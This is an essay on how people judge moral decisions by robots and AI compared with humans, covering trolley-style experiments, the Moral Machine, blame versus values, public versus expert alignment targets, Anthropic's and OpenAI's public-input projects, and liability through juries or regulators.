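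Recent research casts doubt on the expectation that robots should be more willing than humans to sacrifice someone. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarizes a 2025 paper in which Malle's team reported thirteen studies of dilemmas like this one. People held humans and robots to similar norms, and the main remaining difference was that they blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Norms do seem to differ in means-end dilemmas. Chu and Liu (2023, cited in Chen and Xie) found that more people thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should.

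### Same norm, different blame

People can hold a human and a robot to the same norm and still blame them differently, because blame also depends on excuses. Suppose a juror thinks whoever is at the switch should divert the train, but the repairman there freezes because he can't bring himself to kill a colleague. The juror can imagine feeling the same and may forgive him while still thinking he did the wrong thing. A robot that fails to act doesn't have this excuse, because people don't expect it to feel horror. Malle's team similarly attributes the difference to people empathizing with the human but not with the robot.

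The difference can also favor the machine. In the fertilizer experiment by Stuart and Kneer, participants thought polluting the groundwater was about equally wrong whether a human or a robot did it, but in most versions they blamed the robot somewhat less. The humans in that story did not face a terrible choice, so they had less claim to sympathy.

People often expect a robot to divert the train, but they usually blame a human less for doing nothing. *I Need Your Advice* also raises this conflict for a robot that advises a repairman, and offers no simple answer as to which action the robot should recommend. If the repairman diverts the train on the robot's advice, people may blame him more than if he had ignored it.

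*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in which 447 people in China chatted with an AI and then read its advice on a dilemma. Participants credited the AI with slightly more moral emotion when it accepted harm to one person to save more people than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they took the advice as concern for the people it would save. However, participants did not rate whether they wanted the AI to give that advice.

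### Forty million choices about a car

The best-known study of what people want from machines is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Edmond Awad and seven colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

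The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted countries into three groups by how similar their answers were. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan, China and several Islamic countries. In the Southern group, which included much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. A car programmed to match average opinion in one region would therefore sometimes go against opinion in another.

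The sample was huge but not representative, since visitors chose to take part and many were young, college-educated men. A more basic criticism is that the site made people choose, so someone who thinks a pedestrian's gender should be irrelevant had no way to say so. Suppose 80 of 100 visitors hold that view, while 14 think women should come first and 6 think men should. If 48 of the 80 pick the woman, 62 percent of all answers will favor sparing women, although only 14 visitors think women should come first.

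Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) by adding the option of treating both sides equally. Most participants chose that option, preferring that cars ignore gender, age and status. This is strong evidence against using the Moral Machine's rankings of people as instructions for a car. It is weaker evidence against the finding that people want to save more lives, because someone can value every life equally and still prefer that fewer people die.

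Many people would rather machines did not make such decisions at all. In an earlier paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies. In the first six, participants were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. The Moral Machine could not record that opinion either, because every answer left the decision with the car.

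### Fair chances or better outcomes

When helping one side would do slightly more good, treating both sides equally can mean giving up that benefit. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports experiments on how people make this trade-off. In one pair of studies, with 323 participants, an emergency-response leader has one ambulance for two simultaneous accidents. Each accident has a driver who will be paralyzed unless the ambulance arrives in time, and the second also has another person with a minor injury. The leader can send the ambulance to either accident or flip a coin.

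When the extra injury was a bruised ankle, about half the participants chose to flip a coin, which gives both drivers the same chance. When the extra person would lose a finger, about 60 percent sent the ambulance to the second accident, but about a third still preferred the coin. So most people follow neither a rule of doing the most good nor one of always giving equal chances. They seem to think some benefits are too small to justify denying someone a fair chance. All the decision-makers in these stories were human.

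*The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (Kneer and Viehoff, 2025) compared human and AI decision-makers in dilemmas about scarce resources. Chen and Xie report that people more often thought an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than thought a human should. An ambulance service could therefore meet objections if it replaced its dispatchers with software that made the same choices, because some people who would let a human send the ambulance where it does slightly more good would want the software to flip a coin.

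This value fork is the reverse of the one in the first mine-train experiments, where people expected robots to be more consequentialist than humans. This may be because the mine train offers a choice between acting and doing nothing, while the ambulance has to go somewhere. People may have wanted the robot to do something useful in an emergency, rather than always maximize the number of survivors.

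*Innocence over utilitarianism* suggests that people want robots to consider more than the number of lives saved. It reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

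People might also prefer fairness because they dislike machines making moral decisions. With a coin flip, the software doesn't have to decide whose injury matters more. Researchers could test this by having a human choose the rule in advance, so that the software only applies it. If people object to a machine making the decision rather than to unequal treatment, they should then be more willing to accept the rule that does the most good.

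### When the programmers come into view

Chen and Xie studied what happens when people are reminded that humans program machines. In August 2025 they gave the mine-train dilemma to 1,002 US adults, recruited to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. About 250 people read each of four versions. Participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible and whether it should happen.

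| Who is at the switch | Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | The repairman's | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | The robot's | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | The robot's | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | The engineers', in programming it to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The results on permissibility were the same for the repairman and the robot. On what should happen, the result was 5.6 points higher for the robot, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.14). These findings agree with the thirteen studies by Malle's team. Kneer and Viehoff had also argued that value forks, where people apply different moral standards to humans and machines, are unlikely in dilemmas like this one because most people already favor saving the larger number whoever decides.

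Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by roughly 8 to 13 points compared with mentioning only the robot. Every robot has programmers, so participants who read only about the robot could have thought of them, but apparently many did not. People who knew more about AI responded much like everyone else, which suggests that the reminder did more than correct a misunderstanding about how robots work.

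Chen and Xie slightly overstate the change when they call it a substantial shift toward rule-based judgment, since more than 60 percent of participants still approved of diverting the train in every version. Some individual comparisons are also borderline. For example, permissibility was 8.2 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, with a p-value of 0.05. Combining the two versions that mention engineers and comparing them with the two that don't gives firmer evidence. The difference in permissibility is then about 9 points, and could plausibly be from 3 to 15.

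The answers also depended on whether people were asked what was permissible or what should happen. Of the 333 people who said diverting the train was impermissible, 89 said it should happen anyway. They may have misread a question, or thought every option was wrong and killing one person was the least bad. A developer who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose which answer to use.

### Three targets for a machine's behavior

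Chen and Xie use these results to separate three possible targets for developers trying to make an AI follow human values: how a human should act in a situation, how an AI should act in it, and how a designer should program the AI to act. For ambulance software, these would be people's views on what a human dispatcher should do, what the software should do, and what rule its engineers should write. Earlier studies of value forks compared only how the human and the AI should act.

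People can approve of a machine's action but object once they learn that someone planned it, even though the software does whatever its engineers make it do. In the mine-train experiment, 78.7 percent thought the robot should divert the train, while 65.3 percent thought engineers should program it to. An AI that matched public opinion about how AIs should act could therefore become less acceptable after lawyers at a trial showed jurors who had written its rules and why.

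Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that programming turns a tragic exception into a policy, because a repairman decides about one emergency, while the engineers decide that the robot will kill one person to save four in every future emergency. The second is that people object to letting a machine make such a decision, whatever it decides.

Participants' written reasons only partly support the second explanation. The objection that robots should not make life-or-death decisions was the main theme for 7.6 percent of those who read about the robot alone and 12.4 percent of those who judged the programmed robot. But it was the main theme for only 5.6 percent of those who judged the engineers, even though approval was about as low in that group. A language model sorted the answers into themes, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as tentative.

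The first explanation is harder to assess, because thinking about policy can also make people more consequentialist. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that human decisions are spread over many people, so nobody used to face the combined choice that programmers and regulators now do. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. Someone who faces this choice once might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. Engineers whose robots will face it 1,000 times know that always choosing the certain rescue would save 1,000 people, while always gambling would almost certainly save close to 1,500.

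Chen and Xie's participants, by contrast, became less willing to sacrifice one person for four when they thought about the people writing the rule. A study could directly test whether people object to the policy or to the machine by having a human write a rule for other humans, such as a mining company's manual that tells repairmen to divert the train. If approval fell as much as it did for the engineers, the objection would be to the policy.

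The experiment also described the robot only as "programmed", without explaining how. Many current AI systems learn much of their behavior from data, so their engineers may never have written a rule about whom to sacrifice. People might judge engineers less strictly if the robot had learned the behavior in training, or more strictly if they thought the engineers had released a machine without knowing what it would do.

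## Should AI be aligned to public judgment or to expert judgment?

Whichever of Chen and Xie's three targets a developer chooses, someone has to decide how the human, the AI or the designer should act. The developer could follow public ethics (the moral judgments of ordinary people) or expert ethics (those of people trained in ethics, law or risk analysis). They could use either to decide how fast a driverless car passes a school or how many false alarms a diagnostic program gives, and a jury may later examine those decisions.

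### The case for public judgment

Millions of people may have to live with the moral choices in an AI system. Training in philosophy doesn't give anyone an extra vote on other matters that affect everybody, such as speed limits, and it is hard to see why it should here. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) similarly starts from the position that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone.

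Consent is another reason to favor public judgment. Elaine Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's road test. Companies can't ask every pedestrian for permission, so a decision by the public is the closest available substitute. It is imperfect because a majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

The law already gives public judgment a role. Jurors decide on behalf of their community what reasonable care requires. California's consumer expectations test for defective products gives public judgment a larger role, because the public's expectations help define a defect even if an engineer thinks those expectations are too high.

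Companies also have a practical reason to align AI to public judgment. Juries will apply it anyway, so a company that satisfies a panel of ethicists but not jurors may have to pay damages. However, this is a reason to avoid whatever jurors punish, which may not be the same as doing what they think is right.

### The case for expert judgment

Experts usually know more about risk than the public does. Woods argues that people should ask whether a machine is more dangerous than the alternative, but instead ask whether it is dangerous. When computers began to control aircraft, pilots warned that the computers would introduce new risks. They did, but flying still became far safer.

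Woods also distinguishes choices that affect only the chooser from those that affect others. A patient who prefers a less accurate human doctor mostly bears the risk himself. If he makes the same choice for his child, or insists on driving when a safer automated car is available, other people bear it. Public opinion can therefore impose risks on people who had no say in the choice.

Woods even thinks it can make sense to accept machines that are worse than humans if they are likely to improve quickly. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars are forecast to kill 120 in their first year, 100 in their second and 60 in their third. Over three years, 280 people would die instead of 300. But 20 more people would die in the first year, and the forecast might be wrong. Experts can supply the forecast, but their training does not equip them to judge whether it is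 right to impose the first year's added risk on people who never agreed to it.

Experts may also be more consistent. A car needs one rule for each situation, but the public's answers depend on how the question is worded. In Chen and Xie's experiment, for example, mentioning a robot's programmers lowered approval of what the robot did. Trained people can be inconsistent too, like the judges whose findings varied with a taxi driver's first name. Experts have a greater advantage when they write a rule in advance and give their reasons, because others can then check whether the rule treats similar cases alike.

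Protecting minorities is perhaps the strongest argument against aligning AI to public judgment. Psychologists have found that American drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas and Jie M. (2026) tested general-purpose AI models of the kind that some researchers now use to guide cars. Whether the models yielded could depend on a pedestrian's apparent ethnicity, religion, disability or income, among other things, though the biases differed from model to model. A car that copied average human driving could also copy drivers' biases, and a majority vote might not prevent this, because most voters would not be among the pedestrians affected.

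But expertise can't settle every dispute about fairness. Suppose 30 percent of defendants in one group would miss their court date, compared with 20 percent in another. A perfectly accurate bail program would flag the two groups at different rates. A program that flagged them at equal rates would have to misclassify some defendants. A statistician can prove that no program can be fair in both ways here, but choosing between the two kinds of fairness is a moral decision.

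### Values and blame reactions

A developer who wants AI to follow public judgment could align it to people's values, meaning the outcomes and rules they would endorse, or to their blame reactions, meaning how strongly they condemn whoever was involved in a harm.

Suppose a city has to choose between two transport policies. Machines would cause 10 deaths a year under policy A, and human error would cause 14 under policy B. People value the lives equally, but a death caused by a machine draws 1.5 times as much blame. Policy A then has a blame score of 15 (10 × 1.5), and policy B has a score of 14. A developer who minimized blame rather than deaths would choose B, and four more people would die each year.

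The result depends on the multiplier, since policy B wins only if it is above 1.4. In the intersection experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, people at first blamed the self-driving car only about 1.07 times as much as the taxi driver. At that rate policy A would score 10.7 and win easily. But for the taxi company the multiplier was almost 2, so a company that wanted to minimize blame for itself would have a reason to keep its human drivers, even if more people died. (Blame ratings are not units that can really be multiplied by deaths, so these figures show only the direction of the incentive.)

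Minimizing blame can also favor the machine. Suppose a hiring manager would unfairly reject 100 women and an algorithm would unfairly reject 120. If people are only 80 percent as angry at the algorithm, which is roughly the ratio of the emotion scores in Hu and colleagues' study, the algorithm gets an anger score of 96, compared with 100 for the manager. Choosing the algorithm because it provokes less anger would mean unfairly rejecting 20 more women.

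Someone could reply that counting deaths leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as who imposes a risk. Suppose nine of the 14 people who die under policy B are drivers killed by their own mistakes, while all 10 who die under policy A are pedestrians. Five bystanders then die under policy B and 10 under policy A. A person who cared most about those who never accepted the risk could choose B without being biased against machines.

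People may also want someone to answer for a death. A car can't explain what happened, apologize or lose a license as a driver can, and its maker may settle on confidential terms. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their data and accept liability before they put cars on the road. If they do both, four extra deaths become much harder to justify.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by describing both policies and stating that four more people would die under B. If most people still chose B and could explain why, their preference would be a value that a developer should take seriously, even if experts disagreed. If they switched to A, the extra blame they assign to machines would be a poor guide to what they want.

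### What AI models learn from human judgments

The difference between values and blame also matters for training. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Companies then usually have people compare a model's answers, and train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Either stage could teach a model to assign blame the way people do.

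Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They collected the models' answers in 2023, so the results may not apply to current models. In one study, they reused a story by Liu and Du about a semi-automated car that kills a pedestrian. In another, they used a new story that the models could not have seen in training. When a car suddenly changes lanes, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk.

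| Blame rating (1–10) | Human driver | Machine driver |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated car: 325 people in China | 7.42 | 7.92 |
| Semi-automated car: GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Swerving vehicle: 259 people in China | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| Swerving vehicle: GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |
| Swerving vehicle: GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |

GPT-4 assigned more blame to the machine than to the human in both stories, as people did. GPT-3.5 did so only in the new story. In that story, the gap between human and machine was about twice as large for GPT-4 as for people. The gap was larger because GPT-4 assigned less blame to the human driver than people did, while its rating of the machine was almost exactly the same as theirs.

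The wording of the question may explain part of the result. In both stories, the rating for the machine covered "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while the rating for the human covered only the driver. In another study of four unlucky accidents, Chu and colleagues asked about the driver alone. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's actions as more harmful, but rated the car as less responsible than a human driver in two of the accidents. GPT-3.5 rated the car as less responsible in all four. The models' answers often included the explanation that a car has no intentions and that its developers share the responsibility. The apparent bias against machines may therefore be partly a judgment about companies, as it seems to be in people.

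Tests of newer models suggest that such attitudes can change quickly. In 2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, including driving a car (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). On a scale from 1 to 100, every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the test with six newer models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average difference had almost disappeared, and GPT-5 rated the algorithm slightly higher.

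That experiment measured trust rather than blame, and people can blame a machine more without trusting it less. Other recent studies measured something closer to blame, but not for machines. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models held patients about as responsible for unhealthy behavior as people did, but were less willing to say the patients were at fault. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models, like people, judge victims to have better moral character than people who were not wronged. The effect was at least as strong in the models, but unlike people, they did not tend to think less of a victim who had consented to something related. In the simulated criminal trials in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026), AI jurors were harsher toward defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own. Learning whether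 a current model still blames machine drivers more would require repeating Chu and colleagues' experiment on it.

These results are a reason to examine what kind of judgments people make before training a model to match them. If raters prefer answers that condemn a driverless car more harshly than a human driver, a model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. Its bias could affect far more people than that of a juror in a single trial, because the same model might advise thousands of insurers, lawyers and accident victims. Developers also cannot safely rely on a model to tell them what the public thinks. Bo and colleagues point out that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people because they have lost some human biases.

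### Experts working within public limits

Germany has tried a mixture of expert and public judgment. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, with 14 members from fields including law, philosophy, theology and engineering. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

One rule allows automated cars to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Another puts human life above animals and property. If a crash is unavoidable, the car may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who create the risk may not sacrifice those who have no part in it. The commission also said that accountability moves from drivers to the makers and operators of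 the technology.

The ban on choosing by age conflicts with the Moral Machine results but matches the views of most of Bigman and Gray's participants. This apparent conflict between experts and the public therefore came largely from how the question was posed on the Moral Machine website.

The commission and the public differ more on how safe a car should be. The commission required only that automated cars do less harm than human drivers, while the survey mentioned earlier suggests that the public wants a much larger margin. Requiring that margin could lead to more deaths while people wait for better cars, but it gives some protection if a company's safety estimates are too optimistic.

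The commission could only advise, but in 2021 the German parliament made some of the experts' advice binding. Its law on driverless vehicles gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, and engineers have to work out how a car can meet these limits. Voters who dislike the result can replace the politicians, but they can't replace a company's ethics team.

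The same division of labor could work for a diagnostic program. The public would judge how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and specialists would measure the errors and do the calculation. Suppose one setting misses 20 cancers and gives 500 false alarms, and another misses 10 and gives 1,200. If the public thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, the first setting is better, because its errors are equivalent to 1,500 false alarms and the second's to 1,700. If the public thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, the second is better (2,200 against 2,500).

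### Asking a thousand people

AI companies have also asked the public directly, although about chatbots rather than cars. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in October 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write an alternative constitution. They proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them.

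The platform's software divided the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organizers kept only statements that had enough support in both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, which isn't quite fair because the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one, though a minority within either group could still lose. The method's bigger drawback is that it left out the hardest questions. The statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights failed, and so did the statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

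About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each. The two were equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability.

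This result is evidence that public input doesn't have to harm minorities. But the organizers had removed hateful statements and recruited only people who had recently read about and discussed AI. An open vote without these filters might have turned out differently.

The experiment had a limited effect on Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research. Claude's current constitution is mainly the work of insiders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside help came from experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. A California Law Review article, *Corporations Constituting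 Intelligence*, objects that Anthropic still makes the decisions, and adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

In 2025, OpenAI ran a larger international project comparing people's judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

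The 80 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If it refers to choices between pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. The company chose the requests, which determined what people could disagree about.

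OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One reason for caution was that people judging a single answer would not consider wider dangers, such as mass political persuasion. Considering such dangers is a reasonable use of expertise, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

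The company still makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reports that many changes have come from public feedback, but that staff from across the company approve each update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18 update that clarified how models should treat teenagers and respond to false premises, but OpenAI did not link those changes to public input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a survey, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. That is slightly too harsh, since both companies changed something, but neither gave the public a binding vote.

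Some researchers doubt that one set of rules can represent the public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) argues that training a single model on everyone's combined preferences creates an illusion of consensus and can erase minority views. It suggests adapting models to individual users. That could work for a chatbot's tone, but not for a car, whose behavior also affects people outside it. Woods cites surveys in which people wanted self-driving cars to minimize casualties overall, but preferred to ride in one that protected its own passengers. If every buyer could choose, many cars might be programmed in a way that most people think is wrong.

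### Informed and screened opinions

Neither project involved much deliberation. Anthropic's participants voted on statements one at a time, and OpenAI's judged answers without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI also asked people to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, which shows how strongly they felt as well as whether they were for or against. But participants could not see the criteria others had written, so they could not be persuaded by each other's ideas.

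A more informed process would give people accident rates for humans and machines, let them question engineers and crash victims, and have them discuss the trade-offs before they voted. This might correct some mistakes, but discussion can push a group toward extremes, as it did with the mock juries that Schkade and his colleagues studied. Organizers would need a comparison group that received the same information without the discussion, to see whether the information or the discussion had changed people's minds.

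Another approach is to screen public opinion for known biases, but it is hard to decide what counts as a bias. Chu and colleagues point out that harsher judgments of driverless cars could reflect prejudice, but also sensible caution about a new technology, a higher standard for a more capable driver, or useful pressure on companies to improve. If experts removed every difference between how the public judges humans and how it judges machines, they would replace the public's values with their own.

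It would be better to let people screen their own judgments. Half of them could judge a crash caused by a human, and half the same crash caused by a machine. The organizers would then show everyone both versions and ask whether any difference between the two groups' judgments was justified. In a similar comparison by Kneer and Skoczeń, people considered two farmers, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome, and most rated them equally negligent. But in Wilson, Stefanik and Shank's study of moral wrongs, people still judged humans more harshly than AI systems after seeing both. This suggests that many people reject the effect of luck on their judgments of negligence, but stand by at least some of the differences in how they judge humans and machines. A developer would have good reason to discount the effect of luck and to take the differences between humans and machines more seriously.

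### Juries or regulators?

Choosing who decides liability raises the same problem, because juries bring public judgment and regulators bring expertise. Juries judge one accident at a time, with hindsight. The experiments suggest that they will be harsher on a company whose car drives itself, but may be too lenient on the company if a human was supposed to supervise the car. Awad and colleagues think federal rules may be needed because of this leniency. Giving juries more power would therefore not always make companies more careful, nor would limiting it always make judgments fairer.

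Regulators can compare a whole fleet with human drivers and order a correction before anyone else is hurt. But they often depend on data from the companies they regulate, and they face political pressure. A regulator's mistake also affects every car at once. If 100 juries make unrelated mistakes, the awards that are too high and too low may roughly cancel out in a company's total bill, but mistakes from a bias that all the juries share will add up.

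Regulators could set minimum safety standards and require companies to report crashes, while juries decide what injured people should receive and whether a company had hidden a danger. Legislatures and courts would still have to decide how much protection from liability a company gets for meeting the standards. Complete protection would remove the incentive to do better than an outdated rule, but without any protection companies would have to guess what a jury might demand. Courts could compromise by treating compliance as strong evidence of reasonable care, unless the company had withheld information from the regulator.

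Lawmakers could also reduce the influence of blame by making transport companies pay the same amount for each death, whether a machine or an employee caused it. At $5 million per death, policy A would cost $50 million a year and policy B would cost $70 million, so the policy that saved more lives would also be cheaper. A fixed amount would be unfair to families with unusually large losses. It would also treat an honest mistake like a deliberate cover-up, though juries could still punish cover-ups with punitive damages.
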